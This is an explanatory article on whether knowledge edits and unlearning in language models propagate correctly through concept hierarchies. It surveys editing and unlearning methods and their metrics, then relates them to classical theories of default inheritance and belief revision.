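# Do knowledge edits and unlearning propagate correctly through concept hierarchies?

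## What are knowledge edits, unlearning and concept hierarchies?

Knowledge editing and unlearning change a language model after it has been trained. A language model is a neural network that learns many facts while being trained to predict text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A knowledge edit is a targeted change that makes the model give a new answer about a fact or concept. Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Developers want these tools because facts go out of date, and because the law or concerns about misuse may require them to remove some knowledge. Retraining from scratch would also work, but it usually costs too much.

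Knowledge editing and unlearning are harder than they look because facts depend on one another. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024), a collection of test edits about everyday categories, gives the example of editing a model to treat a cobra as a kind of dog. The edit mentions neither barking nor animals, but the model should now answer that cobras bark, because dogs bark, and still answer that cobras are animals, because dogs are animals too.

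A concept hierarchy arranges concepts by "is a kind of" links, such as from cobra to snake to animal. The wider category is the general concept, a narrower category under it is a subconcept, and a member is an individual thing or type that belongs to a category. A cobra could count as a subconcept or a member of "snake", but in the cobra edit it is a member. A property is something that is true of a category's members, and inheritance passes properties down the links. For example, a cobra has scales because it is a snake and snakes have scales. Many of these properties are default rules, which hold unless there is an exception, as penguins are to "birds fly". Powell and colleagues list for dogs that they bark, have fur and four legs, and are mammals, and for snakes that they hiss, have scales and have no legs. Their full lists for the two categories share no entry, so moving the cobra from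 snake to dog should change every listed property. The cobra should still be an animal, because that comes from the level above both categories. A ripple effect is any change in other knowledge that an edit or unlearning causes, wanted or not.

The cobra edit moves a member to another category without changing the categories themselves, so only the cobra should change. A developer can also edit the model's knowledge of a general concept. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) does this by giving the name of one concept the definition of another, so that "publisher", for example, would no longer mean a company that prints and distributes. The links in the hierarchy stay the same, but everything beneath the concept may have to change. Unlearning usually aims to delete a concept or fact, which leaves no new answer to pass down. The questions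 are then how much else should be deleted and whether the model can still work out the deleted fact from what remains.

### How an edit works

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the new statement. The developer gives the model "A cobra is a kind of" and adjusts the weights until "dog" becomes the likely continuation. Nothing in this procedure protects other facts, so the change can affect them too. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on false statements. The model then preferred the new answer every time. But on questions about similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it preferred the right answer only 40.4% of the time, down from 78.1%. Capping the size of the weight change raised this to 70.3%, but the edit then carried over to only 48.7% of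 rephrased prompts. These figures may understate how well fine-tuning can work. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) attributes its poor record to ill-suited implementations and finds it competitive when developers train in standard mini-batches over the accumulated edits.

Other methods look for the place where a model stores a fact and rewrite the weights there. ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in the same paper, came from a tracing experiment. They ran a factual prompt through the model normally, then with noise added to the words that name the subject, then with the same noise but one internal state restored to its clean value. If restoring a state brings back the right answer, that state matters for recalling the fact. Across 1,000 facts, the important states were in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and the feed-forward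 modules (the part of each layer that processes one token at a time) contributed most.

ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ in one such module as a lookup table. A key vector that represents the subject goes in, and a value vector that carries the subject's properties comes out. The method computes a key $k_*$ for the subject, searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model produce the new answer, and then solves

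$$\min_{\hat{W}} \|\hat{W}K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*,$$

where $K$ and $V$ hold the keys and values already stored. The solution adds a single simple (rank-one) matrix to $W$ and disturbs the other entries as little as possible. One detail matters for hierarchies. The search for $v_*$ includes a penalty on "essence drift", which keeps the model's continuations of "{subject} is a" close to the old ones. This is sensible for an edit to Pierre Curie's profession. For the cobra it seems to pull the wrong way, since "A cobra is a" is very nearly the sentence that the edit has to change.

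ROME edits one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts at once by spreading the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as ways to preserve old associations while memorizing new ones. ROME requires the new association to hold exactly, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error over old and new associations together. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7% of the time with MEMIT and 21.0% with ROME applied repeatedly.

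*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to this kind of update. Before changing the weights by $\Delta$, the method multiplies $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$. Here $K_0$ holds the keys of knowledge to preserve, in practice about 100,000 facts drawn at random from Wikipedia. In theory, the update cannot disturb these facts. After 2,000 successive edits to LLaMA3 (8B), answers about neighbouring subjects held up better than with MEMIT (67.9% against 51.6%), but still scored well below the unedited model's 89.5%. The proof covers only the sampled facts, and it holds only approximately because the method rounds small quantities to zero. Random sampling also doesn't separate facts that should survive an edit from facts that depend on it.

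In the remaining approach, the developer leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact before the question, for instance "Imagine that a cobra was a kind of dog". The model has to infer the consequences from its context, and the edit lasts only as long as the sentence stays there.

### How unlearning works

Unlearning uses a forget set, which contains the material the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains the material on which it should keep its performance. Ideally, the resulting model would match one trained on the retain set alone. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out that retraining a large model to make this comparison is generally infeasible. They also distinguish requests to forget particular texts from requests to forget everything about an entity. They consider entity requests significantly harder because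 the developer has to manage the entity's ties to other entities.

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss on a text; gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set, so that the model becomes less and less likely to produce it. The trouble is that this loss has no ceiling, and the push does not weaken once the text has gone. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the outcome catastrophic collapse: general performance quickly drops to zero and the model produces gibberish. Their replacement, NPO, minimizes

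$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 + r^{\beta})\big]$$

over the forget set, where $r$ is the probability of the unwanted answer in the current model divided by its probability in the original one. As $r$ shrinks, the loss approaches zero and the push fades. (When the setting $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.) On a benchmark of invented biographies, NPO combined with training on the retain set gave reasonable results when forgetting half of the data, whereas earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

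RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) works on the model's internal states instead of its answers. As Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, set it out, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\|h(x) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\|h(x) - h_{\text{frozen}}(x)\|^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the internal state at a chosen layer, $u$ a fixed random direction and $c$ its length. The first term drives every text in the forget set toward the same meaningless point. The second holds the retain set to the states of the original model. Their analysis suggests that the later layers, fed with noise, then assign scores to tokens more or less at random, which would explain the wrong or nonsensical answers. RMU still serves as a baseline in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language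 Functions* (2026).

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) describes ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), which trains a model toward a modified version of its own predictions. The method compares the model's predictions after a prefix that introduces an expert on the topic with those after a prefix that introduces a novice. It then multiplies the original predictions by the novice-to-expert ratio, which makes the words a novice would use more likely. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes variants with a separate teacher that never saw the forget set. On the biosecurity questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), where guessing yields 25%, ELM lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7%. RMU lowered it to 30.5%, but the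 RMU model's text on the erased topic was much less fluent.

### What the methods optimize and what the scores measure

Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, write editing and unlearning as a single problem:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta'}\; L_{\text{task}}(\theta'; Q^+) + \lambda_{\text{pres}}\,L_{\text{pres}}(\theta'; Q^-) + \lambda_{\text{reg}}\,R(\theta', \theta)$$

$Q^+$ contains the prompts whose answers should change, and $Q^-$ contains those whose answers should stay the same. The new weights $\theta'$ should give the desired answers on $Q^+$, with penalties for drift on $Q^-$ and for the overall size of the change. The desired answer is the corrected fact for an edit, and a neutral answer that favours nothing in particular for unlearning. Some methods fit this description only loosely. Plain fine-tuning has no penalty for drift, RMU computes both of its loss terms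 on internal states, and prompting changes no weights.

Only the choice of the two sets represents the hierarchy. "The sound a cobra makes is" belongs in $Q^+$, and "Is a cobra an animal?" belongs in $Q^-$. But a developer who uses MEMIT or AlphaEdit as described puts the edited sentence in $Q^+$ and a random sample of Wikipedia in $Q^-$, so neither set specifies whether a cobra should bark.

The usual scores follow the same division.

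| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Share of edited prompts that receive the new answer | "A cobra is a kind of": dog |
| Generalization | The same share on rephrasings of those prompts | "Cobras belong to the category of": dogs |
| Locality | Share of unrelated answers that stay the same | "A trout is a kind of": fish, as before |
| Forget accuracy | Share of correct answers on material the model should have lost (lower is better, down to chance) | Quiz on snakes, after unlearning snakes |
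| Retain accuracy | Share of correct answers on everything else (higher is better) | A general-knowledge exam |

High scores on these measures can be misleading. Many reliability tests use teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester feeds in the correct answer along with the question and has the model predict all of the answer's tokens in one pass. An early mistake therefore can't affect later predictions. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that every editing method it tested scored lower when the model had to generate its answer unaided. Locality scores depend heavily on which facts the tester counts as unrelated. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, accuracy on randomly chosen facts barely changed (24.2% before, 23.2% after), but the damage to facts about similar subjects was severe.

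Suppose two edited models both score 100% on reliability, generalization and locality for the cobra. Both call it a dog however the tester phrases the question, and both still call a trout a fish and a python a snake. But one says the cobra barks and has four legs, while the other says it hisses and has none. Their scores are the same because none of the three tests includes a question about the cobra's properties. A model that denied the cobra was an animal could also pass. Edits to general concepts have the same gap. Wang and colleagues draw their locality prompts at random from unaffiliated concepts, so they had to devise a separate measure for what happens to the edited concept's members. Forget and retain accuracy don't help much with unlearning either. If a developer removes "snake", a quiz on snakes and a general exam may both give the desired results without including any questions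 about cobras or reptiles.

Powell and colleagues test the missing part by measuring what share of the properties that should change after an edit actually do. They call this score consistency. Computing it requires a list of the properties that should change, which they wrote by hand for 41 categories.

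## How do general rules pass to subconcepts, and how do exceptions block them?

Deriving a list of inherited properties, instead of writing it by hand, requires an account of which properties pass down a hierarchy and where exceptions stop them. Logicians and computer scientists developed several such accounts between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. All of them imply that penguins do not fly, but they differ on whether penguins have wings and on some other cases that look almost as simple.

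"Birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" are all ordinary statements. In classical logic, the logic of mathematical proof, "birds fly" has to mean that every bird flies. The three statements can then all be true only if there are no penguins, because a penguin would both fly and not fly. Adding that Tweety is a penguin creates a contradiction, and in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, including that two plus two is five.

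Writing exceptions into the rule, as in "every bird that is not a penguin flies", does not work well. The list of exceptions has no natural end, since kiwis, ostriches and newly hatched sparrows do not fly either. Even with a complete list, a reasoner would have to prove that Tweety is none of the exceptions before concluding that she flies, and it cannot prove this if it knows only that she is a bird.

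Classical logic has difficulty with exceptions because it is monotonic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) defines this to mean that a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when any others are added. In everyday reasoning, however, people who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that she flies, then drop that conclusion when they hear that she is a penguin. A logic is nonmonotonic if a new premise can remove an old conclusion in this way. Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) treats default conclusions as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

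### Default logic

Reiter's default logic, whose journal version appeared in 1980, keeps classical logic for hard facts and adds rules of the form

$$\frac{\gamma : \theta}{\tau}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the prerequisite, $\theta$ the justification and $\tau$ the conclusion. If a reasoner knows $\gamma$ and has no evidence that $\theta$ is false, the reasoner may infer $\tau$. In a normal default the justification and the conclusion are the same, so "birds fly" becomes

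$$\frac{\text{bird} : \text{flies}}{\text{flies}}$$

If Tweety is a bird, and nothing rules out that she flies, then she flies.

Whether a default applies depends on the reasoner's other conclusions, and those depend on which defaults apply. Reiter dealt with this circularity by defining an extension, which is roughly a set of conclusions that reproduces itself. Let $\Gamma$ be the facts and $\Delta$ the defaults. For any candidate set $E$, let $S(E)$ be the smallest set that

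- contains $\Gamma$,
- contains everything that follows from its own members in classical logic, and
- contains $\tau$ whenever $\Delta$ has a default $(\gamma : \theta)/\tau$ with $\gamma$ in $S(E)$ and $\neg\theta$ not in $E$.

A set $E$ is an extension if $S(E) = E$. This definition doesn't specify how to construct an extension, so finding one in effect means guessing a set and then checking it.

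In the penguin case, the facts are that Tweety is a bird and a penguin, and the defaults are the normal versions of "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly". If we guess that she flies, the bird default applies because nothing in the guess denies its conclusion. The penguin default does not apply, because its conclusion contradicts the guess. The result matches the guess, so the guess is an extension. The guess that she does not fly is also an extension, because the penguin default then applies and the bird default does not. If we guess neither, both defaults apply and produce a contradiction, so that guess is not an extension. The theory therefore has two extensions and gives no reason to prefer the one in which Tweety does not fly.

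What is missing is specificity. Penguins are a kind of bird, while birds are not a kind of penguin, so the penguin rule carries narrower information and should win. The plain form of default logic gives all defaults equal standing, and someone has to encode the preference. One way is to add an explicit ordering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version by John Horty, a philosopher who appears several times below, in which placing the penguin default above the bird default eliminates the unwanted extension. The other way is to put the exception into the justification of the bird default:

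$$\frac{\text{bird} : \text{flies} \wedge \neg\text{penguin}}{\text{flies}}$$

Since Tweety is known to be a penguin, this default cannot apply to her, and only one extension remains. The drawback is that every new flightless species requires another change to the rule about birds. Lehmann and Magidor (1992) complained in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that getting the precedence of defaults right in this formalism "needs the hand of an expert".

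### Inheritance networks

In inheritance networks, the preference comes from the hierarchy. Nodes are connected by positive links, where a link from A to B means that As are typically Bs, and negative links, which mean that As are typically not Bs. A path is a chain of links in which only the last may be negative, and it is an argument about the node where it begins. For example, the path from penguin through bird to "flies" is an argument that penguins fly, while the negative link from penguin to "flies" is an argument that they do not.

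Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, mammals typically do not fly, bats do, and baby bats do not. These rules conflict for Stellaluna, a baby bat. The rule about bats overrides the one about mammals, and the rule about baby bats overrides both, so Stellaluna does not fly.

Early programs more or less implemented this by taking the shortest path, on the grounds that nearby information is narrow information. The method is safe when the hierarchy is a tree, with one parent for each node, but it can fail in other hierarchies. *A Clash of Intuitions* (Touretzky, Horty and Thomason, 1987) uses an elephant called Clyde to show how. Clyde is a royal elephant, royal elephants are elephants, elephants are gray, and royal elephants are not gray. The path from Clyde to "gray" goes through "royal elephant" and "elephant" and has three links,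 while the path to "not gray" goes through only "royal elephant" and has two. With only these links, the shortest path gives the correct answer, that Clyde is not gray.

Now suppose somebody adds a direct link from Clyde to "elephant". The link is true but redundant, because the network already implied it. Yet it creates a two-link path to "gray", which ties with the path to "not gray". If the network instead placed Clyde one step lower, in a royal herd whose members are royal elephants, the path to "not gray" would have three links, and the two-link path to "gray" would win. Path length depends on how many links somebody happened to draw, even though royal elephants are a kind of elephant in all three versions of the network.

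David Touretzky's 1986 book *The Mathematics of Inheritance Systems* chose between conflicting arguments by the order of nodes along a path instead of by path length. For Clyde, "royal elephant" is more specific than "elephant" because a path runs from Clyde through "royal elephant" to "elephant". An argument that uses the more specific node preempts one that uses the less specific node. Adding a direct link from Clyde to "elephant" does not remove this path, so Clyde is still not gray.

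The links in such a test need not be strict. All penguins are birds, but many useful category links hold only typically. Logicians call it strong specificity when the narrower concept falls strictly under the wider one, and weak specificity when it does so by default. Touretzky's test can also be hard to compute. *The Tractability of Path-Based Inheritance* proves that his notion of inheritance is NP-hard, even for networks with no cycles or ambiguity, so no algorithm can compute it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP.

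### The Nixon diamond

Specificity settles a conflict only when one concept lies below the other. The standard example of a conflict it cannot settle is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are typically pacifists, and Republicans typically are not. In a network, this forms a diamond with Nixon at the bottom and "pacifist" at the top. Neither "Quaker" nor "Republican" lies below the other, so neither argument preempts the other. A shortest-path program finds two paths of equal length, and either picks one arbitrarily or reports that Nixon both is and is not a pacifist.

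A credulous reasoner draws as many conclusions as possible and keeps the incompatible ones in separate extensions, so Nixon is a pacifist in one extension and not in the other. A skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether he is a pacifist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes credulous conclusions as those a rational reasoner may hold and skeptical conclusions as those a rational reasoner must hold. Credulous reasoning helps someone survey the options before choosing what to do, while skeptical reasoning suits someone deciding which beliefs to add.

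The simplest way to be skeptical is to compute all the extensions and keep what they share. Horty, Richmond Thomason and Touretzky presented a different method in 1987 and published it at length in 1990. Their method builds a single extension directly and drops conflicted arguments as soon as it reaches the conflict. The two methods can give different results. Suppose that pacifists are typically anti-military, that football fans typically are not, and that Nixon is also a football fan. The direct method has already dropped both arguments about pacifism, so no path remains from Nixon through "pacifist" to "anti-military". Nothing then opposes the football argument, which leads to the conclusion that Nixon is not anti-military. Touretzky and colleagues later set out the case against their own proposal. For all the reasoner knows, Nixon might be a pacifist and so might be anti-military, which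 means the reasoner should reserve judgement on that as well.

Accepting only what all extensions share avoids this result but produces another odd one. Suppose Quakers are typically doves, Republicans are typically hawks, nobody is both a dove and a hawk, and both groups are typically political. Nixon is then political in every extension, but in one because he is a dove and in the other because he is a hawk, and a skeptic accepts neither reason. Logicians call "Nixon is political" a floating conclusion. In *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, Horty (2002) argues that such cases count against defining skeptical conclusions as whatever all extensions share. He had earlier taken the more practical view that floating conclusions are acceptable when drawing conclusions is valuable and mistakes do little harm.

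Stein (1991), in *Resolving Ambiguity in Nonmonotonic Inheritance Hierarchies*, proved that the language of path-based inheritance cannot express true skeptical inheritance. The political Nixon example suggests why, since no single path supports the conclusion in both extensions. Her own path-based theory is easier to compute than Touretzky's, with polynomial-time algorithms for both its credulous and its skeptical conclusions.

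### System Z, rational closure and the drowning problem

In default logic, whoever writes the rules sets the priorities. System Z, which Judea Pearl proposed in 1990, computes them from the rules alone. It yields the same ranks as Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure. *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes rational closure as the basic form of inference from such rules, which forms that draw more conclusions can build on.

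The procedure tests whether something could fit the "if" part of a rule without breaking any rule in the set. Rules that pass get rank 0. The procedure then sets them aside and repeats the test on the remaining rules alone, which gives rank 1, and so on. Consider four rules:

1. Birds fly.
2. Birds have wings.
3. Penguins are birds.
4. Penguins do not fly.

A sparrow is a bird that flies, has wings and is not a penguin. It breaks none of the four rules, so "birds fly" and "birds have wings" get rank 0. A penguin cannot satisfy all four, because it would have to fly as a bird and not fly as a penguin. The two penguin rules therefore go on alone to the next round. A penguin that is a flightless bird satisfies both, so "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" get rank 1. The calculation thus ranks the rules for the more specific concept higher, although nobody marked either concept as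 narrower.

The ranks of the rules then determine how abnormal each possible situation is. A situation that breaks no rule has level 0. Any other situation has a level one higher than the highest rank among the rules it breaks. A reasoner who knows $\alpha$ may conclude $\beta$ if

$$\kappa(\alpha \wedge \beta) < \kappa(\alpha \wedge \neg\beta),$$

where $\kappa$ is the lowest level at which the description can be true. For an animal known to be a penguin, the possibilities are as follows.

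| Description of the penguin | Bird rules it breaks | Penguin rules it breaks | Level in System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, has wings, does not fly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird, no wings, does not fly | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird, has wings, flies | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Bird, no wings, flies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Not a bird, does not fly | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Not a bird, flies | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The least abnormal penguins are at level 1. All of them are birds and none fly, so it follows that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. The same comparison still works when irrelevant details are added, so a reasoner can conclude that green birds fly and black penguins do not. But penguins with wings and penguins without wings are both at level 1. Because neither level is lower, the system yields no conclusion about whether penguins have wings.

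In the drowning problem, penguins are exceptional only in not flying, yet they lose every other property that birds have by default. To answer a question about penguins, Lehmann and Magidor's algorithm for rational closure discards the lowest-ranked rules until the remaining ones no longer conflict with something being a penguin. It has to discard "birds fly", and it also discards "birds have wings", which caused no conflict but has the same rank.

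Inheritance networks don't have this problem. No path opposes the one from penguin through bird to "has wings", so that conclusion stands. The negative link to "flies" blocks only conclusions about flying. Even in plain default logic, where the two extensions disagree about whether Tweety flies, she has wings in both.

Lehmann and Magidor knew that exceptional classes inherit nothing in this way, and they defended it. Suppose that most Swedes are blond and tall, and that Jon is a short Swede. Their formalism leaves open whether to expect Jon to be blond. They argued that if most short Swedes turn out to be blond, or dark, anyone can add that as a new rule. But if the system had inferred blond hair by default and only half of short Swedes turned out to be blond, no available rule would cancel the inference, because "short Swedes are typically not blond" would also be false. The argument is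 sound for a language that can express only positive expectations, but their approach requires someone to restate wings, feathers and beaks separately for penguins and for every other exceptional bird. Lehmann and Magidor accepted that useful collections of rules would probably be very large, and they left open the search for a natural method with more inheritance.

They did insist that any such method satisfy one condition, rational monotony. If a reasoner expects birds to fly, and has no expectation that a bird won't be green, the reasoner should also expect green birds to fly. The repaired default "birds fly unless they are penguins" violates this condition on its own. A reasoner using only that default would conclude that a bird flies and would have no reason to expect that the bird isn't a penguin, but would not conclude that penguins fly. Rational closure satisfies the condition because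 it also lets the reasoner conclude that birds are typically not penguins. Not everyone accepts rational monotony as a requirement, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker published a counterexample in 1994.

In *Another perspective on Default Reasoning*, Lehmann presented the lexicographic closure, which allows more inheritance than rational closure. He distinguished two readings of "birds fly". On the prototypical reading, typical birds fly, and since a penguin is not a typical bird, the rule gives no information about it. He considered rational closure correct for this reading. On the presumptive reading, any bird flies unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the rule that birds have wings applies separately in the same way. An exception in one respect, such as a penguin's inability to fly, is then no reason to suspect an exception in another. *A reconstruction of the multipreference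 closure* (2019) explains that, under lexicographic closure, a class inherits as many default properties of more general classes as possible, with preference for the more specific properties.

System Z ranks a situation only by the highest-ranked rule it breaks, whereas the lexicographic closure counts the broken rules at each rank, starting from the top. In the table, the two kinds of flightless bird break no penguin rules, so they tie at rank 1. At rank 0, the winged one breaks one rule and the wingless one breaks two. The winged penguin is therefore less abnormal, so the lexicographic closure includes the rule that penguins have wings.

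Counting broken rules makes the conclusions depend on how the rules are worded. If the two bird rules are merged into "birds fly and have wings", a flightless penguin breaks one rule whether or not it has wings. The counts are then equal, so the conclusion that penguins have wings is lost. Adding "birds have wings" as a separate rule restores it, even though the merged rule already implies that rule. Such rewording does not affect rational closure. Lehmann thought sensitivity to wording was probably a drawback, but one that any presumptive reading would share.

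Lehmann also used these four rules to show how his method differs from the maximum entropy approach. Suppose a reasoner learns that a certain penguin either flies or has no wings. On Lehmann's account, it is still a bird, but a flightless and wingless one, because breaking one penguin rule is worse than breaking any number of bird rules. The maximum entropy approach treats breaking both bird rules as equivalent to breaking the single rule that penguins are birds, so it does not let the reasoner conclude that the animal is a bird.

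### Where theories of inheritance disagree

Inheritance networks avoid the drowning problem, but theories of how they should work differ. *A Clash of Intuitions* compares several that all handle Clyde's redundant link correctly and treat Nixon's case as ambiguous, yet give conflicting answers on other networks. The choice between credulous and skeptical reasoning only partly explains these conflicts.

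Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a contradiction. If a network has the links "elephants are gray" and "elephants are not gray", the two are compatible in classical logic as long as there are no elephants. In default logic they are compatible even if there are some, since a reasoner can infer that one elephant is gray and another is not. Touretzky's 1986 theory classifies the network as inconsistent, on the grounds that nobody can sensibly believe both that the typical elephant is gray and that it isn't.

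Theories also differ in the direction they build arguments. On the downward view, a concept passes its properties to its subconcepts, while on the upward view, an argument starts from the most specific concept and adds one link at a time. For example, a club's members might typically be both Quakers and Republicans, while the members of one branch are typically not Republicans. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, so a skeptical reasoner draws no conclusion about whether the club's members are pacifists. On the downward view, the branch then has nothing to inherit, so the reasoner draws no conclusion about its members either. On the upward view, the reasoner concludes that the branch's members are pacifists, because the opposing argument through "Republican" doesn't apply to them. The upward view reaches more conclusions, but its credulous version can also produce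 extensions in which an ordinary subconcept disagrees with the concept above it. Touretzky and colleagues found agreement between the two levels intuitively desirable, but suspected that enforcing it might eliminate the upward view's extra conclusions.

The disagreement most relevant to exceptions is about how far preemption reaches. Two rules give different answers when Clyde is both a royal elephant and an African elephant. Royal and African elephants are both kinds of elephant, elephants are gray, royal elephants are not gray, and the network has no direct link between "African elephant" and "gray". Under Touretzky's stricter rule, on-path preemption, "royal elephant" can defeat only an argument that skips over it. The path through "African elephant" does not, so Clyde's color is ambiguous. In 1986, Erik Sandewall proposed a more permissive rule, off-path preemption. He argued that African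 elephants are gray only because elephants are, and that royal elephants already override what holds of elephants in general. Clyde is therefore not gray, which seems right for elephants.

Touretzky and colleagues then keep the network's links but change its labels. George is a marine and a chaplain. Marines and chaplains are typically men, men typically drink beer, and chaplains typically do not. Off-path preemption implies that George does not drink beer, by the same reasoning that worked for Clyde, but few people would feel sure of this. Marines are not typical men and may well drink more than most. Since the two networks have the same shape, a rule based only on shape cannot give a firm answer for Clyde without also giving one for George.

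Schlechta and Makinson (1992), in *On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance*, continued this work and found that the competing approaches run into problems even in quite simple diagrams. Touretzky and colleagues suspected that there may be no single best theory, just as there are alternative logics. They thought the missing information in George's case was how much marines drink. If marines drink a great deal, one could add a direct link from "marine" to "beer drinker". The link would be redundant for marines in general, who already inherit beer drinking from men, but for George it would be independent evidence against what he inherits from chaplains, making his case another Nixon diamond.

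## What should change when a rule, an exception or a category link is edited?

With a theory of inheritance, a reasoner can work out what follows from a fixed set of rules and category links. An edit changes the set, so the simplest way to find its correct consequences is to change one statement and work out the conclusions again. A small network is enough to show how this goes:

- Sparrows are birds, penguins are birds, and birds are animals.
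- Animals breathe.
- Birds fly, and birds have wings.
- Penguins do not fly.

The category links have no exceptions, and the other statements are default rules. One of the edits also involves fish, which are animals and have gills. The table describes a reasoner that stores only these statements and derives everything else by the rules of an inheritance network, where a narrower concept overrides a wider one. "No opinion" means that the reasoner can derive neither a statement nor its opposite.

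| Edit | Bird | Sparrow | Penguin | Animal | Where theories disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "birds have beaks" | Has a beak | Has a beak | Has a beak | No change | Rational closure gives no opinion on penguins' beaks |
| Withdraw "birds fly" | No opinion on flying | No opinion on flying | Still does not fly | No change | Under rational closure, penguins gain wings |
| Replace "birds fly" with "birds do not fly" | Does not fly | Does not fly | Still does not fly | No change | Under rational closure, penguins gain wings |
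| Withdraw "penguins do not fly" | No change | No change | Flies | No change | A standard principle of belief change forbids new beliefs after a removal |
| Move penguins from birds to fish | No change | No change | Gains gills, loses wings, still does not fly | No change | Penguins might keep their wings, or count as both birds and fish |
| Delete "bird" | Gone | No opinion on flying or wings | Loses wings, still does not fly | No change | Sparrows and penguins might or might not remain animals |

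Properties pass down the hierarchy, not up, so nothing typical of animals changes in any row. An edit can still affect beliefs about *some* animals. In this network, birds are the only reason to believe that some animals fly, so that belief loses its support if someone withdraws or reverses "birds fly".

The entries about wings come from the drowning problem. Once someone withdraws "birds fly", penguins are no longer exceptional birds, so they inherit wings under rational closure. A tester who used rational closure as the standard would therefore expect an edit about flying to change an answer about wings, while one who used an inheritance network would expect that answer to stay the same.

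Whichever standard the tester picks, a model can fail it by over-spreading (changing knowledge that should have stayed the same) or under-spreading (leaving knowledge that should have changed).

### Withdrawing a rule and reversing it

Withdrawing "birds fly" leaves the reasoner with no opinion about whether sparrows fly, while reversing it leads the reasoner to believe that they do not. This distinction is central to belief revision, the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the dominant theory, known as AGM after their initials, in 1985.

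AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set $K$ that contains everything that follows from its own members. Expansion, written $K + p$, adds the sentence $p$ and its consequences. Contraction, $K \div p$, removes $p$ along with whatever else has to go so that $p$ no longer follows. Revision, $K * p$, adds $p$ and removes enough to keep the set consistent. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision through the other two:

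$$K * p = (K \div \neg p) + p$$

To reverse "birds fly", an agent first withdraws it and then adds "birds do not fly". A knowledge edit involves both steps, which together are called a revision, while unlearning involves only the withdrawal, called a contraction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) gives six basic postulates for contraction, of which four matter here:

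- Success: $p$ does not follow from $K \div p$, unless $p$ is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: $K \div p$ contains nothing that was not already in $K$.
- Vacuity: if $p$ was not in $K$, then $K \div p$ is the same as $K$.
- Recovery: $(K \div p) + p$ contains everything that was in $K$.

Unlearning a fact succeeds only if the model stops stating it and the fact can't be inferred from the facts that remain in the model. This is a stricter standard than most unlearning tests use.

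A model's scores show whether it has lost a belief or reversed it. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn "birds fly" and then asks it yes-or-no questions about which birds fly. A model that has lost the belief should be right about half the time. If it scores 0%, it has learned that birds do not fly, and anyone can recover the original fact by reversing its answers.

Even when the prompt states the withdrawal openly, models tend to abandon conclusions that still hold. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority, or the one with the highest score if nobody had priority. One candidate had priority, and every model chose correctly. They then withdrew the priority. When another candidate had the highest score, the models changed their answer correctly 93.1% of the time. When the original candidate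 also had the highest score, so that the answer should have stayed the same, they were right only 46.7% of the time. Letting the models write out brief reasoning raised this to 74.5%. The models seem to have dropped the conclusion because one reason for it was gone, even though another still supported it. The experiment changed no weights, but an unlearning method could similarly remove "sparrows fly" from a model that had independent grounds for it.

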